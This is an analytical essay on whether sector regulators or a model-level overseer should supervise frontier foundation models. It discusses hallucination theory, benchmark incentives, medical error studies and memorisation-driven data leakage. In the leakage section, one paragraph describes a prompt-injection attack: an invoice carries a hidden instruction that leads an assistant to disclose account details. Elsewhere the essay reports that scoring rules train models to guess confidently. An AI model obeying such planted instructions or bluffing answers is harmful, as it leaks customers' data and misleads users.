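# Sector regulators and the oversight of frontier foundation models

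## The argument and the terms it uses

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks and industries. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time, and only a few companies build them. Hospitals, banks and law firms use products that run on these models, and each answers to an agency that supervises its industry. Lawmakers have to decide whether those agencies can also oversee the models or whether a different kind of body is needed.

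Suppose a hospital and a bank use the same foundation model. A doctor asks the hospital's assistant for a child's dose of a drug, and it gives a figure ten times too high, in the same tone as its correct answers. At the bank, a clerk asks a different product built on the same model to draft a letter, and the draft includes another customer's account details. The wrong dose is a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. The letter is a case of data leakage, the disclosure of confidential data through a model or the system around it. Both cases are invented, but *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), which deals mainly with healthcare, notes that financial firms have similar worries about factual errors and breaches of privacy.

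### How one model reaches a hospital and a bank

Both products start with a developer, the company that trains a foundation model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the work in stages, which often overlap. The developer first collects and cleans an immense amount of data, much of it from the internet. In the next stage, pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from that data. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad stock of information. During pretraining, the model can also store particular passages in a form that someone can later reproduce, which researchers call memorisation.

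Pretraining produces a base model. In post-training, the developer uses examples and rewards to shape how the model answers and acts. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model further on a chosen dataset, such as a large set of radiological images. Another, reinforcement learning, rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward may be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and coding, on whether the answer is correct. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications.

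A model is different from the product built on it. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes a model from a system, which combines one or more models with other components. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system with a chat interface, web access and content filters. Some components are there for safety, such as a filter that blocks harmful outputs. The developer may sell access to the model through a programming interface so that another company can build its own product with it. After release, companies keep changing the product through further fine-tuning and by connecting it to databases of recent facts.

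There is usually a vendor between the developer and the hospital. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, give the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation pretrains a language model, a second fine-tunes it for the app, and two unrelated hospitals supply the fine-tuning data, so at least four organisations contribute to one product. A bank's vendor could start from the same base model and fine-tune it on financial records instead. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), the downstream firm brings specialised data and expertise, while the developer supplies both the model and the computing infrastructure for fine-tuning it, so the vendor may not do this work on its own premises.

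The deployer, at the end of the chain, is the hospital, bank, vendor or other body that puts a model to use. The European Union's AI Act defines the roles a little differently. A "provider", in the definitions reproduced by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and markets it under their own name. This includes both the vendor of the transcription app and the company that trained the underlying model. Teichmann (2026), writing on the Act, prefers four roles: foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. One company can also hold several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot.

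A longer chain makes a fault harder to trace. Hopkins and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model to a blended soup, in which one contributor's ingredients are hard to separate from another's. A vendor normally knows its direct suppliers but may know little about their suppliers, and an update to the base model can break the vendor's product without warning. An inspector who examines only the finished transcription app may find that it invents doses but be unable to tell whose work caused the error.

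### Sector regulators and model-level overseers

A sector regulator is an agency whose powers cover one industry or kind of product, such as banks or medical devices. One example is the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom. A company falls within the FCA's remit, or "perimeter", because of its financial activities, whatever software it uses. The first recommendation in the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (July 2026) is to "secure and adapt" this perimeter. According to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), the review considered the activity-based approach broadly sound, but under pressure mainly where general-purpose AI outside the perimeter shapes consumers' decisions.

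A model-level overseer is a body that oversees foundation models and their developers, whatever industry uses the models. The clearest example is the European Commission's AI Office, whose powers do not depend on whether the customer is a hospital or a bank. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Office can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission says the Office can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues".

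The two kinds of body can work together. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a national authority can ask the AI Office to request a model's technical documentation if the authority needs it for its own supervision.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on sector regulators draws on claims that usually appear separately in government papers, legal scholarship and technical work. The reconstruction below orders these claims to show how they depend on one another.

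1. The false dose and the leaked account details both arise in the model, before any industry uses it.
2. They share a cause, opacity: the inability of outsiders, and often of developers, to see why a model produces an output.
3. A sector regulator's powers stop at its own industry.
4. Only an examination of how the developer trained the model can check for such failures.
5. Existing agencies lack the access and the skill to carry out that examination.

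Conclusion: oversight by sector regulators alone cannot work.

Premise 1 places the fault with the developer, and premise 3 is that the agency can't reach it there. Premise 4 rules out the reply that a health regulator could test the hospital's assistant and leave the developer alone. Premise 5 is the argument against extending every agency's powers to developers by legislation, but it holds only while agencies are short of access and staff. The conclusion would follow without premise 2. That premise is more useful in arguing for a single overseer, because if opacity is behind both the dose and the letter, one examination of the model might cover both.

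The word "alone" also limits the conclusion. Even if every premise is true, a model-level overseer might fail for different reasons, and someone would still have to make sure that the hospital checks its doses.

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation government response*, from February 2024, is the closest published statement of the argument. It warns that a flaw in one general-purpose model could cause harm across the whole economy, for example if a biased model underpins both healthcare and recruitment. It adds that general-purpose systems do not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit. Many regulators struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that train the most powerful systems, while the organisations that deploy them may be badly placed to find or reduce the risks. The government expected that every country would eventually want binding rules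 for developers.

The same document illustrates the legal side of the problem with an invented case. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British vendor, and a rejected candidate sues. The vendor had built the tool on a foreign developer's foundation model, which was trained on biased employment records. The law commonly places liability on the last company in the chain, here the accountancy firm, and sometimes on the vendor. The developer, whose training data caused the discrimination, is hard to hold liable.

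But the UK government did not go nearly as far as the five premises. It held that regulators do better to focus on use for the large majority of AI systems, since the level of risk depends on where and how people use AI. It also acknowledged that some regulators can already enforce existing laws against developers, which contradicts premise 3 in its absolute form. The government based its discussion of general-purpose systems on gaps in legal remits. It did not attribute different failures to a shared opacity or claim that only examining training can detect them.

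Premise 1 has better support elsewhere. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, which introduced the term "foundation model", warned that a foundation model's defects "are inherited by all the adapted models downstream". They also thought that a model capable of producing toxic text might be tolerable if downstream companies took proper precautions, so a defect that passes to every product need not harm every user. Later changes can also alter the model itself. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that modifications after training vary so much that one model can behave in markedly different ways on seemingly similar tasks. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that companies that modify a model can undermine safety measures its developer built in.

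The claim of a common cause has less support. *Who is Responsible?* (2025), a survey of responsible generative AI, discusses black-box models, leakage of training data and hallucination together as technical challenges, but listing them together does not show that one produces the others. The survey warns against treating even hallucinations as a single class of error.

Much of the dispute over premise 4 concerns the word "only". *Governing AI Agents* (2025) holds that auditors with access to a model's code and training data could identify safety problems more effectively. This supports better audits but does not show how much an auditor could learn without such access. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* argues, by contrast, that evaluating a model apart from its use cannot adequately reveal concrete harms, because these depend on both the model and its application.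 For example, a wrong dose matters much more if a nurse acts on it at once than if a pharmacist checks every prescription, and an inspector cannot learn from the model's training records which of these the hospital has arranged.

As for premise 5, government agencies are not the only bodies that lack access. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) finds that audits of foundation models rely mostly on standardised benchmarks, and that auditors often have limited access to components such as weights and training data. Sector regulators do have some of the skills that audits require. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2024) describes audits of models as highly technical, and audits of applications as typically requiring knowledge of the field, which a medical or banking regulator already has.

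The best-known proposals for regulating frontier models are motivated by other dangers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models more narrowly, as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Such risks might justify an overseer even if hospitals and banks could manage wrong doses and leaked letters by themselves. But the case for controlling weapons risks does not support moving the oversight of ordinary errors away from sector regulators.

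### Two senses of "architectural"

Premise 1 is tempting to shorten: the failures are "architectural". The word has two senses, and the argument comes out differently in each.

In the strict sense, a failure is architectural if it results from the design of the network, meaning how its artificial neurons connect and pass information along. Most leading models share one design, the transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. The EU's AI Act uses "architecture" in this strict sense. The European Commission's *Annex 12*, which lists the documentation required for general-purpose models, has an entry for "the architecture and number of parameters" and a separate heading for the development process.

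Used loosely, "architecture" covers anything fixed before deployment, including the training data and the rewards. Bommasani and colleagues came close to this sense when they chose the word "foundation" partly to suggest "architectural stability", thinking more of a building than of the layout of a network.

If the transformer design itself produced false doses, as the strict sense requires, every developer's transformer would be prone to them, and no change of data or rewards would remove the fault. Premise 1 would then be a very strong claim and hard to prove. Premise 4 would serve no purpose, because examining one developer's training records would reveal nothing about a defect common to all transformers. Nor could an overseer order a repair, short of demanding a new kind of network. The remaining practical remedies would be rules about use, such as a pharmacist's check on every dose or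 a ban on the assistant in children's wards. Sector regulators impose measures of this sort, so in the strict sense the argument supports the agencies it was meant to replace.

The loose sense suits the argument better. Two transformers may fail at different rates because their developers chose different texts or rewarded different answers. A training-level audit would look for such causes by going beyond tests of a model's outputs to examine the data, objectives, rewards and internal workings that produced its behaviour. But in this sense the failures no longer look inevitable. If a developer can reduce them by training differently, an outsider may be able to measure the improvement by testing the outputs, which makes "only" harder to defend. An argument that switches between the two senses can therefore appear to show that the failures are inevitable and that an audit is needed, without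 establishing both claims under a single sense.

"Model-level failure" is a safer name for the loose sense. It means a failure caused by a model's design, data or training, and not by how one industry uses the model. The last condition matters most for fine-tuning. Suppose the bank's vendor had fine-tuned the model on old customer letters and the model later reproduced one. The cause would lie in training, before deployment, but the vendor would have done that training for a bank with the bank's records, and the financial regulator could ask the bank why it handed them over. If the account details came instead from a live database that the bank had connected to the assistant, the leak would not be a model-level failure.

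## Why models state falsehoods, in medicine and elsewhere

According to Premise 1, the false dose originates in the model. The best-developed theory of hallucination is consistent with this, but it attributes the cause to the statistics of the training text, whatever the network's design. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves, without assuming a transformer, that a pretrained model will state certain kinds of falsehood at a predictable minimum rate, even if every document in its training data is true.

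### Facts that appear only once

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about what a named woman ate for lunch last Tuesday. Nobody who missed the original post could work out whether it is true. A model can, however, learn the rule behind systematic facts. It can correctly state that 572 is smaller than 120,523 even if that statement was not in its training data, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to get such facts wrong.

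The proof also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days when she forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the pieces of information it produces with a given probability appear in real text at about that rate. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards accurate prediction of text.

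Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these mentions concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere else. The Good–Turing estimate uses the share of items seen once to estimate how often the next item will be new. By this estimate, about 20 per cent of birthday mentions in further text would concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training data. A calibrated model states birthdays for such people roughly as often. It has no information about these birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so about 20 per cent of its birthday statements will be false. The people mentioned once are used only to estimate how much is missing, and the model may well state their birthdays correctly.

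Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on the rate of false statements is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, minus the model's miscalibration and two corrections that are usually small. One correction shrinks as the number of training documents grows, and the other shrinks as the ratio of plausible falsehoods to facts rises. The proof assumes that the documents are independent, that each contains at most one fact and none is false, and that unseen claims are on average equally likely to be true.

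The result is narrower than the title suggests. If half of all posts about lunches describe a lunch that no other post mentions, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. But most academic articles appear in several indexes and on their authors' websites, so the same reasoning does not predict that a model will invent references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may cause those errors.

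Miao and Kearns tested the theory with simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), hallucination followed the share of new facts as predicted. But the exact coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. The 20 per cent in the birthday example is therefore better read as a rough indication of scale than as a forecast for any real model.

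### From judging a statement to producing one

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to errors of every kind. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI. Its central idea is that producing only valid statements is harder than telling valid statements from invalid ones, so a model that would misjudge which statements are valid must also produce some invalid ones.

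They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the same source as the training text and half are random falsehoods. Let |V| be the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. The bound is then:

rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misjudgement − |V|/|E| − δ

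The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of real text that the judge would accept and the share of the model's own output that it would accept.

The proof adds up the judge's two kinds of mistake. The judge accepts a falsehood only when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model will sometimes produce it. Rejected truths lead to false output less directly. Suppose valid statements that the judge rejects make up 10 per cent of real text. About 10 per cent of a calibrated model's output will then also be statements below the threshold. Valid statements can make up very little of this output, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of it must be false. The factor of 2 arises because truths and falsehoods each make up only half of the test.

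Suppose a model misjudges 10 per cent of a test about birthdays. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3 per cent. If δ is 2 per cent, at least 2 × 10 − 0.3 − 2 = 17.7 per cent of the model's statements must be false.

The bound assumes error-free training data, and the errors in real data would normally raise the model's error rate further. The bound is also informative only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that standard pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its training loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

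For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a more exact version of the birthday result, which also allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know":

rate of false output ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with a real answer, and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question. If s is 20 per cent, |E| is 364, N is a billion and calibration is perfect, the minimum is 18.9 per cent. With a million examples it drops to 7.7 per cent, because the proof's margin for chance is wider in a smaller sample.

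A model's design can also cause errors. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two, so they could not match "her mind" or "his mind" to a "she" or "he" at the start of a sentence. More recently, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Language models process text in chunks, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spells the word out and counts correctly.

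Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The lower bound on hallucination applies to base models, whose pretraining naturally leads to calibration. But a hospital normally buys a model after post-training, so the bound does not explain why the hospital's assistant gives a wrong dose when it could decline to answer.

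### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers and researchers score models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Even a guess with only a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer scores zero. A developer that optimises a model for such tests therefore trains it to guess.

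"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. An answer with a chance c of being right then scores c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only when c is greater than t.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
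|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could still rate such a reply below an answer with some falsehoods. Training on human preferences may also discourage models from admitting uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models, which score answers during post-training, inherit human raters' preference for confident and fluent replies.

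Some scoring has begun to penalise wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, gives 10 per cent of its main index to accuracy on a factual test and 5 per cent to avoiding wrong guesses on it. If a model answers half the questions correctly and declines the rest, a further guess raises its expected score only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. This deters guessing much more than having no penalty, though the factual test is a small part of the index. Showing that an incentive to guess exists also does not show how much of any given model's guessing it causes.

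### What medical studies have found

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim et al., 2025) compares seven general-purpose models with four medical ones on seven tasks covering medical reasoning and biomedical information retrieval. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6 per cent for the general-purpose models and 51.3 per cent for the medical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share rose from 87.6 per cent to more than 97 per cent when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Such prompts significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4 per cent of the comparisons.

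Kim and colleagues conclude that safety comes more from broad pretraining than from narrow medical training. If so, a vendor cannot easily repair a weak base model, as one would expect from premise 1. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of medical training. Some of the medical models in the project were adapted from Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama, and a fairer test would compare each of these with the same Llama model without the medical training.

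Physicians who audited the remaining errors attributed 64 to 72 per cent of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than gaps in knowledge. The theory that models get facts wrong when those facts appear once in the training data concerns gaps in knowledge, so it can explain only a minority of these errors.

In another part of the project, seven people with medical degrees or equivalent expertise checked what five models wrote about 20 published hospital cases. When the models had to put events in order, the hallucination rate was 24.6 per cent for GPT-4o, 2.25 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The choice of model made a large difference, though newer models have since replaced all three.

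In *Multi model assurance analysis*, other researchers gave six models 300 simulated cases, each with one invented detail, such as a non-existent laboratory test. According to eMarketer, the models returned inaccurate information in 50 to 82 per cent of cases. A warning in the prompt that some details might be inaccurate reduced the average rate from 66 to 44 per cent.

Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a much larger study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine and elsewhere analysed more than a million prompts across nine leading models and found that the models could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or social media discussions.

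The planted errors fit premise 1 less well than the invented dose. The model is at fault for accepting a false entry, but the entry comes from the hospital's records, and the vendor could have put a warning in the prompt. In the 300-case experiment, that warning removed a third of the errors without any change to the model.

### Harm, detection and records

A wrong answer about a dose can injure someone, so a model should be more confident before answering than in most other uses. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the users. If a hospital regards a wrong dose as 99 times as bad as a correct one is useful, its assistant should answer only when it is more than 99 per cent confident. A bank that wants ideas for a newsletter could accept much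 lower confidence, so no single default threshold suits both.

Medical tests are not necessarily stricter. Med-HALT, a benchmark that Kim and colleagues used, awards one point for a correct answer and deducts a quarter of a point for a wrong one. Answering therefore gains points on average whenever the chance of being right is above 20 per cent, as it is even for a blind guess among four options.

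There is less evidence of actual injury than of error. In a survey with 70 complete responses, Kim and colleagues found that 91.8 per cent of respondents had come across medical hallucinations and 84.7 per cent thought these could harm patients. The survey recorded experience and opinion, and did not count injured patients. Kim and colleagues describe the respondents as clinicians, but only 23 of the 75 participants were physicians, and 29 were medical researchers or scientists.

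Errors are also hard to detect. A pharmacist would probably notice a tenfold overdose of a common drug, but might not notice a smaller error with a rare one. The seven experts who checked the hospital cases often disagreed. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was 0.272 on the type of hallucination and 0.347 on the level of risk. In one summary, an annotator objected that the model had left out the patient's earlier gastric bypass, while two others objected to the dates. A doctor who reads only the summary cannot see such an omission.

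Records can help because many medical facts are arbitrary in Kalai and Vempala's sense. No pretraining can supply a new patient's weight or allergies, so the assistant has to get them from the hospital. By contrast, the standard dose of a common drug appears many times in medical text, and adjusting it for weight follows a rule, so the theory gives no reason to expect a model to get it wrong. Training text may cover doses for children less well. Respan (2026), a software vendor, lists them with rare diseases among the subjects where training text is sparse.

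When a model is given the source text, Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that it must hallucinate, because a check against the source can filter out false statements. Respan cites a study of real clinical summaries with a hallucination rate of 1.47 per cent and an omission rate of 3.45 per cent. Both rates are low, but 44 per cent of the hallucinations were major, and they were concentrated in the section that sets out the plan for the patient. Kim and colleagues found retrieval less effective when a model had trouble reconciling the retrieved information with what it had already learned.

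### How often current models guess

If hallucination came from the transformer itself, leading models should guess at similar rates on the same questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that allows this comparison. The test originally had 6,000 questions in six fields, including health and law. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 for the current version.

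The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it cannot answer correctly. A model that gets 80 per cent of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 50 per cent gives a false answer to 10 per cent of all questions.

Artificial Analysis reports the figures below for OpenAI's models in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It reports those for Claude Opus 5.5 and for both Gemini models at high effort in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the one for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort on its results page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

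| Model | Developer | Effort | Rate of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

Chance cannot explain a spread this wide, because the margin of error for a model that fails to answer 600 questions correctly is about four percentage points either way. Differences in effort settings may explain part of it, since "maximum" at one company need not match "high" at another. But Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) notes that "high" was the model's top setting, so Google's low figure does not come from running it at reduced effort.

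These figures count against premise 1 if "architectural" is taken strictly. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses nearly three times as often at the higher setting as at the lower one, and because it is the same model at both, differences between networks cannot explain the change. They could explain some of the gap between companies, since developers do not publish their designs in full.

Developers have also changed their rates quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88 per cent, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*. These older figures come from an earlier set of questions, so the exact size of Google's improvement is uncertain, but revised questions alone can't explain a fall from 88 to 4 per cent.

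A model that rarely guesses may still know little. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, guesses on only 8 per cent of the questions it cannot answer correctly. The most accurate model on the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly. A hospital needs to know both how often a model guesses and how often it is correct, because an assistant that declines most questions would be safe but of little use.

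Premise 1 holds up much better in the loose sense. The tendency to guess differs greatly between models before any hospital adopts them, and training is the most plausible reason. Artificial Analysis measured that tendency by asking questions and grading the answers, which a health regulator could also do. An outsider cannot tell from the scores which data or rewards led Gemini 4 Argon to decline to answer where GPT-6.2 Astra guesses, and would need information from the developers to find out.

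## How confidential data leaks, in finance and elsewhere

The model could have memorised the account details in the bank's letter when the vendor fine-tuned it, or the assistant could have copied them from the wrong record in the bank's database. A model's context is the text it works from when it answers, including the user's request, earlier messages and any documents the assistant has looked up. The model can repeat any of this text to whoever is asking.

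An outsider can also make a model disclose data from its context through an attack called prompt injection. Suppose a fraudster emails the bank an invoice containing a hidden instruction for any AI system that reads it to include recent account details in its reply. The model receives the bank's instructions and the invoice as one stream of text, so it may follow the fraudster's instruction as if the bank had written it.

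Confidential data can also leak without a model repeating it. An employee may paste customer records into an outside chatbot that the bank has not approved. Thieves may also break into the servers where a company keeps its chat logs and other files, a risk that predates language models. A policy brief from the research institute Stanford HAI (2026) identifies privacy risks at several stages of a model's life, including memorisation, prompt injection and what users disclose to chatbots.

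Premise 1 is that leaks arise in the model before any industry uses it. This describes memorisation well but prompt injection only partly, because training makes the model prone to follow hidden instructions, but the bank decides which records the assistant can open. If the assistant can open only the file of the customer it is writing to, a hidden instruction cannot make it look up anyone else's. The premise is wrong for staff uploads and stolen files, because that data would have leaked however the developer had trained the model.

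Machine-learning researchers also use "data leakage" for an unrelated problem, in which test questions end up in the training data and inflate a model's score. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a model designed to protect privacy, mentions removing test sets from the training data, which guards against this second kind of leakage.

### What makes a model memorise

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) identified three things that raise memorisation. The researchers studied GPT-Neo, a family of open models with public training data. They gave each model the beginning of a passage from that data and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 50 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and 50 of them came to about 25 words.

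Larger models memorised more. A tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages they completed by 19 percentage points. The models reproduced heavily repeated passages much more often than those that occurred only a few times in the training data, which they rarely reproduced. Longer prompts also drew out more memorised text. The largest model completed 33 per cent of the test passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65 per cent when prompted with 450.

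These percentages are high because Carlini and colleagues chose many repeated passages. They estimated that a model with six billion parameters had memorised at least 1 per cent of its whole training data. They also ruled out lucky guessing as the main explanation, because GPT-2, which was trained on different text, completed about 6 per cent of the test passages, compared with 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) puts earlier estimates of the memorised share at between 0.1 and 10 per cent.

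The size of the training set matters too. *Hubble* (2025) describes eight models that differ in size, amount of training data and whether the researchers had planted test passages in that data. It found that a model memorises a passage less well when the passage makes up a smaller share of the training data, an effect it calls dilution. One customer's letter would make up a much larger share of the few thousand letters a vendor might use for fine-tuning than of the data a frontier developer collects for pretraining, so the vendor's training probably poses a greater risk to a bank than the developer's. However, *Hubble* tested pretraining, and fine-tuning may behave differently.

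Most of this research measures what a model can reproduce when somebody tries to extract its training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, also measured what three open models reproduce when nobody is trying. They searched the complete training data for every output. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence from outside the training data, at most 3 outputs in 10,000 were complete copies of 50 tokens or more. When the prompt was the start of a training document, 14 to 52 outputs in 10,000 were.

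In three of four comparisons, the models copied a similar amount of training text or more when given no prompt or one common word, compared with when they were given the start of a training document. Most of the copied text was licences, computer code and templates, which appear many times in the training data.

Commercial products have filters and refusals that these open models lack. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) still recovered long passages of some books from four production models of 2025, though most attempts yielded 10 per cent of a book or less. They mainly tried books that another model had memorised heavily, so their results are a poor guide to whether a model would reproduce a private letter that appears only once in its training data.

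A model can also produce a sentence that was not in its training data, because the sentence is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares passages from the training data with similar passages from outside it. When the missing ending was ten tokens long, OLMo 2 32B, an open model, correctly completed 7.54 per cent of Wikipedia passages from its training data and 1.84 per cent of passages that could not have been in it. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore prediction.

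A blind guess at an eight-digit account number has a 1 in 100 million chance of being right, so if a model gives the correct number, that number was almost certainly in its training data or its context.

Cooper and colleagues also show that a model can memorise a passage without posing any practical risk of leaking it. Llama 3.1 70B may give a 50-token passage from a book a probability of only about 10⁻²⁷, which can still be evidence of memorisation if comparable passages from outside the training data score even lower. But in practice nobody could obtain the passage by prompting the model repeatedly.

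### Why learning rare cases can require memorising them

Training a model not to memorise at all may make it less accurate. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that an algorithm may have to memorise rare cases to come close to the best possible accuracy.

The proof concerns algorithms that sort examples into classes, such as one a bank might use to label payments as honest or fraudulent. Most payments resemble thousands of others, but many unusual kinds appear only once in the training data. The algorithm cannot infer the right label for such a payment from the rest of the data, so unless it memorises the label, it will probably get later payments of that kind wrong.

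When a training set contains only one example of a kind of payment, memorising its label helps only if that kind comes up again. Some of these examples are outliers that are unlikely to recur. Others belong to rare kinds that each account for perhaps one payment in 50,000 but together make up a noticeable share of all payments. The algorithm cannot tell the two apart from one example, so it has to memorise the labels of the outliers as well or lose accuracy on the rare kinds.

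Feldman defines the memorisation of an example's label as a difference between two probabilities:

memorisation = Pr(correct label after training with the example) − Pr(correct label after training without it)

If the algorithm labels a strange payment correctly 95 per cent of the time when trained on it and 20 per cent of the time when trained without it, the score is the difference, 0.75. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when the score exceeds a threshold such as 0.5.

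An algorithm that does not memorise training examples can be much less accurate. Feldman considers 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 possible kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 per cent of the examples, or 8,500, are then the only one of their kind. Each of these that the algorithm fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error rate. With ten classes, an algorithm that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of about 15 per cent.

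*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that later experiments with images and language supported Feldman's theory, but finds it unclear how far it applies to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, arguing that memorising rare examples can also help a model combine what it has learned.

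None of this shows that a useful model has to store account numbers, because Feldman's theorem is about labels. Remembering that a strange payment was fraudulent helps a bank judge similar payments, but remembering the payer's account number does not help with any other customer. A vendor can also remove many such numbers before training, since they follow a fixed format. Google filtered out certain personal information before it trained VaultGemma, though such a filter is unlikely to catch everything.

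### Removing duplicates

Repetition sharply increases memorisation, so the simplest remedy is to delete repeated passages before training. Carlini and colleagues found that this should help but would not prevent every leak, since models memorise some passages that have only a few copies. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, models can also form a memory from passages that overlap or closely resemble each other. A search for exact duplicates misses such passages.

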